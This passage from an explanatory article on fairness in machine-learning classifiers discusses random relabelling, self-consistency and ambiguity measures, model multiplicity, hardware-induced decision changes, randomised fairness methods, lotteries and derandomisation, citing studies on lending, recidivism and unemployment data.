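Self-consistency also distinguishes the two classifiers whose tables of results were identical. The fixed rule scores 1, while the perfect predictor that flips 30 percent of its decisions scores 0.58.

*Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least two models in a set give different decisions. Unlike self-consistency, it tends to grow with the number of models. The second lender's expected ambiguity is 9 percent with two runs of random relabelling and 23 percent with ten, so comparisons are meaningful only between sets of the same size.

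Long and colleagues use ambiguity together with *score deviation*, the standard deviation of a person's score across models. Score deviation can miss random relabelling entirely, because the coin changes decisions but not scores. An evaluator can avoid this problem by treating each decision as a score of 0 or 1, which gives a deviation of about 0.43 for the lender's 240 rejected applicants.

All three measures require more than one model, so random relabelling is easy to hide from someone who sees only one. A computer generates its random choices from a starting number called the *seed*. If the lender fixes the seed, the same 60 or so applicants receive the extra loans every time, and anyone who inspects that one model, or reruns the procedure with the same seed, finds it repeatable. To detect the randomness, an evaluator has to change the seed and run the relabelling again, which a customer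 who has bought only the finished decisions cannot do.

### How fair models can disagree about everybody

Good scores for fairness and accuracy put almost no limit on ambiguity. Proposition 3.1 of Long and colleagues concerns $m$ models that each have an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in every group, so they are equally accurate for all groups. It says that such models can disagree about

$$\min(100\%,\ m\varepsilon)$$

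of the people in a dataset.

In the proof, the models make their errors on different people. Each group is divided into blocks, each containing a share $\varepsilon$ of its members. The first model misclassifies everyone in the first block of each group and nobody else, the second model does the same with the second block, and so on. Each person in a used block receives a wrong decision from one model and the right decision from the others, so the models disagree about that person. For $m \geq 2$, $m$ models therefore disagree about a share $m\varepsilon$ of the people, until the blocks run out. With an error of 10 percent, ten models disagree about everybody, although any two of them agree on 80 percent of people.

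The version published later that year, *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, shows that this can also happen under statistical parity. The construction extends to equalized odds if each model wrongly rejects the same share of good risks in each group and wrongly accepts the same share of bad risks in each group. Suppose two groups each contain 100 good risks and 100 bad risks. The first model wrongly rejects ten of the good risks and wrongly accepts ten of the bad risks in each group. Nine other models make the same number of each mistake, but each model misjudges different applicants. All ten models have a true positive rate of 90 percent, a false positive rate of 10 percent and no parity gap. Yet each of the 400 applicants receives exactly one wrong decision from the ten models.

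These models are artificial, and the proof allows them to be as complicated as necessary. Real models trained on the same records tend to make many of the same mistakes. The proposition therefore shows how much disagreement the usual scores permit, but not how much occurs in practice.

Long and colleagues give an example in which a fairness constraint increases disagreement between models, even though it rules some models out. A classifier accepts everyone above a threshold on a single feature, and a threshold of zero has the lowest error. At that threshold, the equalized-odds gap, here the average of the differences in true and false positive rates between groups, is 0.15. If the gap must be at most 0.1, the threshold can move far enough in either direction to satisfy the constraint, because accepting everybody and rejecting everybody both give a gap of zero. The best permitted threshold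 on one side of zero has the same error as the best one on the other side. The constraint therefore leaves two best classifiers instead of one, and they disagree about everyone whose feature value lies between their thresholds.

An exact tie like this needs carefully chosen data. With real applicants, one threshold would usually be slightly more accurate, but the difference could be too small to detect in a test sample.

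### Disagreement in real datasets

Long and colleagues trained ten base models of each type on the same data, changing only the seed, and then applied fairness methods to them. In one dataset, of 50,000 records from Brazil's college entrance exam, the models predicted the humanities score. The fairest models had an equalized-odds gap of 0.04, compared with 0.28 for the base models, and accuracy fell only from 67 to 66 percent. But under two of the methods, the models' scores for about half the students varied much more from seed to seed than before, while those for the other half varied less.

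In a student-performance task with random forests, predictions remained consistent for roughly half the students after a fairness method was applied. Predictions for 20 percent of the students were comparable to a coin flip.

Part of this increase could come from how the methods report their results. A base model's score might move only from 0.49 to 0.51, while the output of a method that reports decisions would jump from 0 to 1. Long and colleagues checked this by converting the base models' scores to decisions as well. They set aside the people whose results barely varied either before or after the fairness method. The largest group among the rest went from no deviation to a median of about 0.15, so the method itself had added disagreement.

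How much retrained models agree depends on the method. A third method produced models that agreed on about 90 percent of the students in the exam data. Versions of the same method with strict and lenient constraints had similar score deviations, both well above the base models'. This suggests that how a method closes the gap matters more than how far it closes it.

Classifiers can be unstable even without a fairness method. When Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on resamples of the COMPAS data, about half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, which made their predictions effectively arbitrary. These values are as low as those of people whom random relabelling accepts with a probability of 0.2 or more. Low self-consistency is therefore not enough to show that a method decides at random, and an evaluator needs to compare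 it with the base model's self-consistency. On the Adult data, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but decisions were less stable for men than for women.

### Were the benchmarks already fair?

Cooper and colleagues also found that most benchmarks were close to fair before anyone applied a fairness method. On COMPAS, the false positive rates of their logistic regressions differed by an average of 2.1 percentage points between white and non-white defendants. Individual models varied widely around such averages. A researcher who trained only a few models could therefore find a large gap by chance and then credit a fairness method with removing it.

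This is a good argument for training many models, but the claim about fairness covers only error rates, and a dataset with similar error rates can still have a large parity gap. The claim also does not always hold. The exam models of Long and colleagues had an equalized-odds gap of 0.28 with every seed they compared, so the gap was not due to chance in one training run.

The published false negative rates also seem hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of them as shares of the high earners. On the Adult data, Cooper and colleagues report rates of 5.3 percent for women and 11.6 percent for men, with an overall error of about 17 percent. Under that definition, the models would have missed high earners amounting to only about 3 percent of all people, and the other 14 points of error would have to be low earners predicted to have high incomes. The models would then predict a high income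 for about 36 percent of people, although only 24 percent have one and standard classifiers on these data usually predict one for fewer than that.

The figures make more sense as shares of *all* women and *all* men. In that case, the models would have missed about 49 percent of high-earning women and 38 percent of high-earning men. The gap would be about 10 points instead of 6.3, and women would be worse off, not men. Cooper and colleagues list Adult as an exception to their finding, but if they calculated the rates the same way elsewhere, some of the small gaps there could be misleading too.

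### Averaging models

Averaging many models reduces the influence of any one seed. Long and colleagues prove that if two lenders each average the scores of $m$ independently trained models, the probability that their averages for a given applicant differ by $\nu$ or more is at most

$$4e^{-\nu^2 m/2}.$$

The guarantee is weak for small differences, since it requires almost 900 models to keep the probability of a difference of 0.1 below 5 percent. In the experiments, averaging just 30 models on the exam data and 17 on a second education dataset brought the largest score deviations down to the base models' level.

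An average of fair models is not guaranteed to be fair. Random relabelling is an extreme case, because averaging undoes it. Each of the second lender's 240 rejected applicants gets a loan in about a quarter of the runs, so a majority vote over many runs rejects nearly all of them and the parity gap returns to 20 points. Averaging is therefore a useful test of whether chance closed the gap. The methods that Long and colleagues averaged passed this test, with equalized-odds gaps of 0.04 and 0.06 on the two education datasets. Boundary shift would also pass if retraining did not change the base model's scores too much.

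Groups may not benefit equally from averaging. Ko (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, found that accuracy improved most for minority groups as more neural networks were averaged, and recommended adding networks even after overall accuracy stopped rising. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) tested fifteen tasks with five network designs and found that the group already ahead often gained most. Its explanation is that the networks' predictions differ more for some groups than for others, and averaging helps most where they differ. A lender would therefore have to recheck each group's error rates after averaging.

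### Declining to decide

Averaging cannot settle cases in which the models split evenly, because a second set of models might produce the opposite majority. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the system abstain unless self-consistency reaches a chosen minimum, which they set at 0.75 in their experiments. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree to reach that minimum.

On the Adult data, random forests had an average error of 17 percent. Abstaining reduced it to 8 percent among the people who still received a decision. The error would have been close to 40 percent among the rest, so the method had mostly identified people whom the models classified poorly. However, abstaining leaves many people without a decision, and on COMPAS almost half would have fallen below the minimum. Cooper and colleagues reduced abstentions by averaging models in batches and then taking a vote among the averages,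 but on Adult this raised the error to 14 percent.

Results that leave out the undecided cases can be badly misleading. If the rule were applied to random relabelling, it would abstain on all 240 of the second lender's rejected protected applicants, because their self-consistency is only 0.625. The other 60 protected applicants would all be accepted, compared with 40 percent of applicants outside the group. The results would show a 60-point advantage for the protected group, even though four-fifths of its members had received no decision.

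Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, tested abstention on several standard datasets. On American census income data, abstaining from the 11 percent of cases with the lowest self-consistency reduced the error from 22 to 19 percent. The parity gap rose from 18 to 19 points, and the equalized-odds gap barely changed. Rosenblatt and Witter note that this seems to contradict one of the main claims of Cooper and colleagues. The two studies used different models and sometimes different groups, which may explain some of the difference.

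They also found that self-consistency depends on apparently minor settings. Changing the maximum depth of the decision trees had little effect on accuracy, but it moved some people's estimated self-consistency across almost its whole range. An uncertainty estimate calculated directly from one model's predicted probability was steadier and better matched the actual variation in outcomes. However, this estimate would not detect random relabelling because it does not compare separate runs.

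Abstention may also affect small groups most, because models tend to be less certain about people who are rare in the training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstaining in those cases can widen differences in accuracy. Cooper and colleagues, however, say that passing more of one group's cases to another process is arguably better than judging that group more arbitrarily, and they found that unequal abstention was uncommon. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes abstaining on a subgroup only when the data contain enough evidence to rule out both accepting all its members and rejecting all of them. Members of a subgroup too small to provide that evidence receive the prediction that fits the broader groups they belong to.

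### A recidivism tool in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 possible replacements and measured how often they agreed. All were simple scoring systems that add up whole-number points, with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates on the training data. They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019.

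Two randomly chosen models agreed about a randomly chosen person 91 percent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent of people. This is much better than the theoretical minimum. Singh and Castillo prove that if $K$ models misclassify an average share $\bar{L}$ of people, and $K\bar{L}$ is a whole number, average self-consistency must be at least

$$1 - \frac{2K}{K-1}\,\bar{L}(1-\bar{L}).$$

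Other values of $K\bar{L}$ need a small correction. With 78 models and an error of 35 percent, roughly that of the unconstrained scoring systems in the study, the minimum is about 54 percent. The models did much better than this minimum because they mostly misclassified the same people, even though they gave quite different weights to the same facts about an inmate.

Singh and Castillo conclude that disagreement was limited. However, random relabelling also gives the second lender an average self-consistency of 91 percent, and its runs never disagree about 76 percent of applicants. The average alone would therefore not distinguish a pool of sensible models from random relabelling, but the location of the disagreements does. The scoring systems disagreed mainly about people near the threshold for high risk, while random relabelling is equally unstable for every rejected protected applicant,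 however low the score.

To resolve the disagreements, Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk any of the models assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. On the test data, this policy was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 64.6 percent for a single scoring system without the fairness search. It wrongly flagged fewer of the people who did not reoffend (27.8 percent, compared with 43.0 percent) but missed more of those who did (31.1 percent, compared with 17.0 percent). It also had a higher balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes, than averaging the models or picking one at random.

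The gain in accuracy may be partly due to the training data. For people released between 2015 and 2018, the data included only those already known to have reoffended, because the others' five-year observation periods had not ended. As a result, about 55 percent of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29 percent of the test cases. Models trained on such data are likely to overestimate risk, so a policy that lowers their predictions has an advantage. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this, but argue that anyone training a model on recent releases would face the same problem.

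The policy also depends on how many models are in the pool, since adding one can lower a person's assigned risk but never raise it. If the second lender accepted everyone accepted by at least one of ten runs of random relabelling, it would approve about 94 percent of the 240 rejected protected applicants. Singh and Castillo's results may not carry over to other prison systems or to more complex models. The scoring systems may also have agreed more than usual because they were required to have small gaps in error rates and never to raise the risk score for rehabilitative progress.

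### The same model on different hardware

A decision can change even without retraining, because different chips and programs round numbers differently as they calculate. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the trained model, the records and the threshold fixed and varied only how the computer ran the model. They used public data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions, with both standard classifiers and language models that answered a yes-or-no question about each person.

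The smaller language model made all 204,204 decisions the same way in careful 32-bit arithmetic as in the 64-bit reference. A faster setting that rounds some numbers more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, and the two sets of people affected only partly overlapped. Storing numbers in 8 bits, a common way to reduce the cost of running language models, changed 3,654 decisions, or 1.8 percent.

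For a larger language model, the 8-bit version changed the result of a fairness test. The task was to predict who was employed, and the test allowed gaps of up to 5 percentage points between men and women:

| | Selected | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit reference | 44.7% | 5.67 points | 5.15 points |
| 8-bit version | 54.4% | 4.17 points | 3.94 points |
| 8-bit version, same number selected as the reference | 44.7% | 5.41 points | 4.81 points |

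The 8-bit version passed both tests that the reference had failed, but it also selected many more people. When Zhang and Chu adjusted its threshold to select the same number as the reference, it failed the parity test. Its remaining improvements over the reference were too small to distinguish from sampling error. They therefore do not claim that the 8-bit version is fairer. Every pass-or-fail result that changed at the original thresholds was also so close to the limit that a different test sample could have changed it.

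Retraining had a larger effect than rounding. Giving a small neural network a new seed changed 6 of its 60 test results, while coarser rounding alone changed none of the results for the standard classifiers. But fixing the seed and keeping the trained model does not guarantee that the same people will be selected, because rounding can still change decisions after an audit, for example when a company moves an approved model to cheaper hardware. Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor list the permitted hardware and number formats in advance, run the model under each and report the range of results.

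### Consistent and wrong

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. A lender who always rejects the same creditworthy applicants has perfect self-consistency. Measuring self-consistency does not require the recorded labels, which Cooper and colleagues consider an advantage when those labels may be biased. But if every resample of the records contains the same prejudice, the models can all learn it and agree with each other. RisCanvi's current formula gives the same risk score whenever staff enter the same information, but in Singh and Castillo's test it missed 84 percent of the people who went on to reoffend.

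A lottery can be designed to survive retraining. Suppose the second lender replaces its coin tosses with a rule that accepts every rejected protected applicant whose application number is divisible by four. If the numbers are unrelated to creditworthiness, this closes the gap with the same expected loss of accuracy as random relabelling. The same people receive loans in every run as long as the base model rejects the same applicants, so self-consistency is 1 and ambiguity is zero. A majority vote over repeated runs would also leave the gap closed. To detect this lottery, the evaluator would need to use the previous section's test of whether applicants' features predict who received the extra loans.

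## Arguments over whether random decisions are unfair

The problem with random relabelling may not be its use of chance. A lender that gives loans to everyone whose application number is divisible by four doesn't use chance, but it chooses no better than random relabelling does. Some widely respected fairness methods also use chance, and some philosophers argue that fairness can require it.

### Coin tosses in respected methods

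Hardt and colleagues proposed the best-known post-processing method for equalized odds. In its simplest form, the method adjusts a classifier's finished decisions using only the decision and the applicant's group. Any such adjustment consists of four probabilities: the chance of a loan for people the classifier accepted and for people it rejected, in each of the two groups. The label error and the groups' error rates are linear functions of these probabilities, so finding the best combination is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

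Suppose a third lender has 100 good risks and 100 bad risks in each group:

| | Outside the protected group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Good risks accepted | 80 | 60 |
| Bad risks accepted | 20 | 15 |

Equalized odds requires the two numbers in each row to match. If the lender can't randomize, it can only keep a group's decisions, reverse them all, accept everybody or reject everybody. The rows then match only if it accepts everybody in both groups or rejects everybody in both. Randomizing lets the lender satisfy equalized odds by leaving the protected group's decisions unchanged and cancelling each loan outside the group with probability one quarter. On average, 60 good risks and 15 bad risks outside the group keep their loans. This is the most accurate way to satisfy equalized odds using only the finished decisions, and it raises the label error from 23.75 to 27.5 percent. It is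 random relabelling in reverse, because it takes loans from people outside the protected group without considering how creditworthy they are.

If the lender has scores, it can also move each group's threshold. That is enough for equal opportunity, but equalized odds constrains two rates, and one threshold per group often cannot match both. Suppose the lender accepts 60 good risks and 15 bad ones in the protected group, and a stricter threshold outside it accepts 65 good and 10 bad. Raising that threshold further can reduce the good risks to 60, but it cannot increase the bad ones to 15. To match the protected group exactly, the lender has to make its decisions outside the group worse on purpose, and the coin is one way to do that.

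A small tolerance can make the coin unnecessary. If the third lender allows differences of up to 5 percentage points, the stricter threshold passes without coin tosses and has a label error of 25 percent. Cruz and Hardt give a similar example, in which exact equality requires randomising but a tolerance of 0.05 does not.

The probabilities can be arbitrary. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the linear program that sets them may have more than one solution. Suppose the lender had the same acceptance rates, but each group contained 40 good risks and 160 bad ones. The lender could cancel a quarter of the loans outside the protected group or reject everybody. Either choice would satisfy equalized odds with a label error of 20 percent, so accuracy and equalized odds together would not determine whether anyone should get a loan.

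Other methods rarely score better than this kind of post-processing on the usual measures. Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of five large sets of American census data. They used 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, four of which had no fairness method, and trained each combination with 50 different settings. To compare models that started from different levels of accuracy, they "unprocessed" each one by resetting its group thresholds to maximise accuracy without regard to fairness. They then took the most accurate unprocessed model and adjusted its thresholds for every level of equalized-odds violation, in steps of 0.01.

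On all five datasets, the adjusted versions of that one model matched or beat all 1,000 models, within 95 percent confidence intervals. On three of the datasets, the model came from a pre-processing or in-processing fairness method, which had helped by producing more accurate scores. The same result held in 11 comparisons in total, including repeats with two racial groups instead of four and on a medical survey. However, the comparisons measured only accuracy and group error rates, so they cannot show whether the people affected by a coin toss had a reasonable complaint.

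In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) use chance to equalise errors while keeping scores calibrated within each group, so that a given score means the same chance of repayment in both. If the groups contain different shares of good risks, only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within each group and also satisfy equalized odds. Pleiss and colleagues therefore equalise just one kind of error, or one weighted sum of the two kinds, by making the scores less informative for the group with the lower error. With probability $\alpha$, each member of that group receives the group's overall share of good risks instead of a personal score.

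Let $g_1$ be the error of the worse-served group, $g_2$ the error of the better-served group, and $g_2^0$ the error that the better-served group would have if all its members received the same score. The required probability is

$$\alpha = \frac{g_1 - g_2}{g_2^0 - g_2}.$$

If the three errors are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, then $\alpha$ is one third. A third of the better-served group, chosen at random, receive a score based only on their group. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method can equalise the chosen error with lower error rates, assuming that nobody can improve the original scores. Even so, they call the method unsatisfactory and doubt that people would accept it in health care or criminal justice. The method could not equalise false positives on the COMPAS data, because the scores for white defendants would have had to be worse than giving every white defendant the same score.

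### How much of the objection is about chance

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) collects three objections to these methods. First, randomising wastes information the decision-maker already has. Second, it is unfair within a group, because the people who lose out are chosen by chance and are not necessarily the hardest to classify. Third, no group prefers the result. When the third lender cancels loans at random, people outside the protected group are worse off and people inside it gain nothing.

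Cancelling loans by application number would be just as wasteful as cancelling them at random. The loss to the better-served group does not depend on chance either. Pleiss and colleagues point out that every calibrated solution to their problem has this defect, and that spreading the mistakes more evenly would not reduce their number. Unlike the respected methods, naive random relabelling avoids the third objection entirely, because it gives loans to the protected group without taking any from other people.

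Unfairness within a group is the objection most closely tied to chance, but it also depends on which applicants the lender chooses between at random. A random choice ignores a useful difference between applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.02, but not between applicants whom the lender cannot tell apart.

Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose collecting more information about people who are hard to classify. A lender could set the number of questions separately for each group, or keep questioning each applicant until the predicted probability rose above an upper limit or fell below a lower one. They tested the first method on the Adult data and on a survey of 70,305 Mexican households, where the task was to identify poor families. With the same average amount of information per person, both groups had lower error rates than under random withholding.

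This works only if the lender can still learn more about applicants. A lender that already has every available fact about every applicant could equalise error rates only by ignoring some facts about the better-served group, which would again be withholding information, though not at random.

### When a lottery may be fairer

A lottery can fit Dwork and colleagues' rule that similar people should have similar chances better than a strict threshold does. Suppose everyone agrees that a difference of 0.02 in score justifies at most a 10-point difference in the chance of a loan. The lender could comply by raising the chance steadily from zero at a score of 0.4 to 100 percent at 0.6. This lottery still uses the scores, and it gives applicants with similar scores similar chances. After the draw, some of these applicants have loans and others do not, which people who care about equal chances can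 accept. The rule does not address the objection that similar applicants should get equal outcomes.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, go further and argue that fairness often requires a lottery. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a *claim*, a fairness-based reason why someone is owed a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them ignores the other's claim, while a lottery at least gives both a chance. When claims differ in strength, Broome favours a weighted lottery, which gives people with stronger claims a better chance but still gives everyone with a claim some chance.

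Random relabelling does not meet Broome's conditions, because it gives strong and weak applicants the same chance. The second invented lender shows how much this matters. It has to accept 60 of its 240 rejected protected applicants. Of the 60 nearest the threshold, 18 are recorded as good risks, and of the other 180, 6 are. A weighted lottery could make each applicant's chance proportional to the share of good risks in their part of the list:

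| | Chance for the nearest 60 | Chance for the other 180 | Good risks accepted (average) | Total label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | 25% | 25% | 6 | 19.8% |
| Weighted lottery | 75% | 8.3% | 14 | 18.2% |
| Boundary shift | 100% | 0% | 18 | 17.4% |

All three methods close the expected gap. The weighted lottery is as random as random relabelling, in that no rejected applicant knows the result in advance, but it recovers two-thirds of the difference between random relabelling and boundary shift. Most of the damage from random relabelling therefore comes from ignoring the scores.

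The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that even a weighted lottery could be very unfair, because someone who stood to lose a finger might win a medicine that another patient needed to survive. Jain and colleagues respond by limiting the lottery to people near the cut-off and giving the good automatically to those with the strongest claims.

They tested this on Swiss records from 2003, covering 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance. The task was to offer help to a quarter of them, targeting those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3 percent of the time, averaged over three kinds of model. Filling half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off reduced this by only 0.8 percentage points.

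Another version used disagreement between retrained models. People whom all 11 models put in the top quarter received a place, and those whom only some put there entered a lottery weighted by the number of models that did. With random forests, the lottery decided 32 percent of the places and reduced performance by 0.2 points. The lender can use instability under retraining to identify where its predictions are too weak to justify a firm decision.

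Jain and colleagues also want to prevent the same people from being rejected everywhere. In earlier work, Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued that a single arbitrary rejection by an employer or lender does not usually wrong the applicant. A lender with a poor screening tool serves its own interests badly, but it has no general duty to applicants to serve them well. Breaking a promise about the criteria or rejecting people because of their race is wrong for other reasons. The moral problem changes when many lenders use the same tool, because the people it misjudges may be unable to borrow from anyone, and an arbitrary rule cannot justify harm on that scale.

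The two classifiers with identical tables of results show the difference. If ten lenders use the fixed rule, all ten reject the same 30 of every 100 good risks. If each lender instead uses its own noisy predictor, which independently flips 30 percent of correct decisions, a good risk has about a six-in-a-million chance of being rejected by all ten. This harms the lenders, because a bad risk who applies to all ten has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one loan. Sharing the random choices would remove the benefit to applicants. If ten copies of the second lender all used the same seed, three-quarters of the rejected protected applicants would still be rejected by all ten.

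When Jain and colleagues simulated more than two decision-makers, a limited lottery that reduced expected utility by 2 percent cut the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20 percent. The researchers do not extend the argument to criminal justice, where defendants are not competing for a scarce good and a court has to judge each case separately. The argument also fits ordinary lending less well than organ donation, because a lender can often make another loan if it expects the borrower to repay.

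### Replacing the coin with a fixed rule

Randomised decisions are hard to test and explain, and people can exploit them by trying again. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, give the example of a randomised spam filter, which a spammer can beat by sending hundreds of copies of a message. They looked for fixed rules that would reproduce a randomised classifier's overall results.

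A lender can make random decisions repeatable by *hashing*, which turns an applicant's data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. The lender accepts the applicant if this number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is below their chance of acceptance. Each of the second lender's 240 rejected applicants has a 25 percent chance, so about a quarter of them would receive loans, and reapplying with the same data would not change the result. Hashing is better than accepting everyone whose chance is above one half, which would reject all 240 and so undo random relabelling, as would a majority vote over many runs.

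Cotter and colleagues prove that hashing preserves group acceptance and error rates well if no single combination of features is too common. When many people have identical data, a fixed rule must accept all or none of them. In experiments on six datasets, the classifiers had to achieve similar true positive rates for a protected group and the whole population. On data about law students, a cut-off of one half changed the difference between these rates by up to 11 percentage points on the test set, compared with up to 3 for hashing.

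But hashing can give different answers to people who are almost identical. Two applicants who each had a 25 percent chance of a particular decision under random relabelling now have a 37.5 percent chance of receiving different decisions, and any difference is permanent. A spammer could also get a message through by changing a few spaces in it. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) proves that hashing is close to the worst possible method for treating similar people similarly, however well the original classifier did so.

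One remedy is to give similar people the same random number. If the lender used one number for all 240 applicants, it would treat them identically, accepting all of them with probability one quarter and otherwise none. The expected parity gap would still be zero, but the actual gap would be 60 points in the protected group's favour if the lender accepted them all and 20 points against the group if it accepted none. Cotter and colleagues therefore divide people into clusters and give everyone in a cluster the same number. Larger clusters protect more similar people from different treatment but preserve group rates less well. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* describes a procedure that preserves the overall results with high probability and only modestly reduces how alike similar people are treated.

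None of these rules makes better use of the applicant's creditworthiness than the original lottery did. Cotter and colleagues credit Nathan Srebro, who co-developed the equalized-odds method, with observing that replacing a random choice with an arbitrary one is not necessarily an improvement.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

A lender faces a similar problem when choosing a model, before it makes any decisions. If several models are equally accurate, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of them, even though the choice determines who gets a loan. Legal scholars have argued that lenders have a civil rights obligation to look for and choose a *less discriminatory algorithm*, a model that performs about as well as the existing one but puts protected groups at less of a disadvantage.

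Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, examine how a mortgage lender with limited resources could search for a less discriminatory model. Using American mortgage records from 2021, they recommend comparing different families of model instead of only adjusting the settings within one family. They argue that fairness metrics alone are not enough to choose a model. Their approach also requires the lender to state its objectives, such as wider access to credit and less harm to minority borrowers, and to show the trade-offs between them under each model.

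This gives the lender a reason for choosing a model, but the reason concerns groups. If the chosen model rejects an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted, that applicant still has no explanation based on their own application. A model can also come out best in the search by chance, so the lender should check its choice on data not used in the search.

Public authorities may owe people more than private companies do. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, connects the randomness of machine learning with legal ideas of arbitrariness and due process. In American law, due process mainly restricts governments, whereas Creel and Hellman discuss employers and private lenders. A random element that is acceptable in a private lender's model could therefore be objectionable in a court's.

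### Three faults that can occur separately

A lender can use chance, ignore relevant information or fail to give a reason for its choices. Random relabelling often has all three faults, which makes them easy to confuse, but other procedures have only some of them or none:

| Procedure | Uses chance | Ignores relevant information | Gives no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling, unannounced | Yes | Yes | Yes |
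| Every fourth application number, unannounced | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal lottery, announced and explained | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weighted lottery, announced and explained | Yes | No | No |
| Boundary shift, announced and explained | No | No | No |
| One of many equally accurate neural networks, chosen without explanation | Yes, in training | No | Yes |

Self-consistency and ambiguity detect the use of chance, so they flag the weighted lottery, which may be defensible, and miss the rule based on application numbers. Tests with planted bias are better at detecting when a method ignores information, provided that the methods accept equal numbers of people and the evaluator counts mistakes on clean labels. These tests would rank the weighted lottery above both random relabelling and the application-number rule, whether or not the decisions changed from one run to the next.

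Measuring whose outcomes a method changes can show whether a lender's stated reason is true. If the lender says it helped the applicants closest to acceptance, an evaluator can check whether the people it added had higher scores than those it left out. No evaluation metric can show whether the lender gave applicants a reason at all, because that depends on what it told them.
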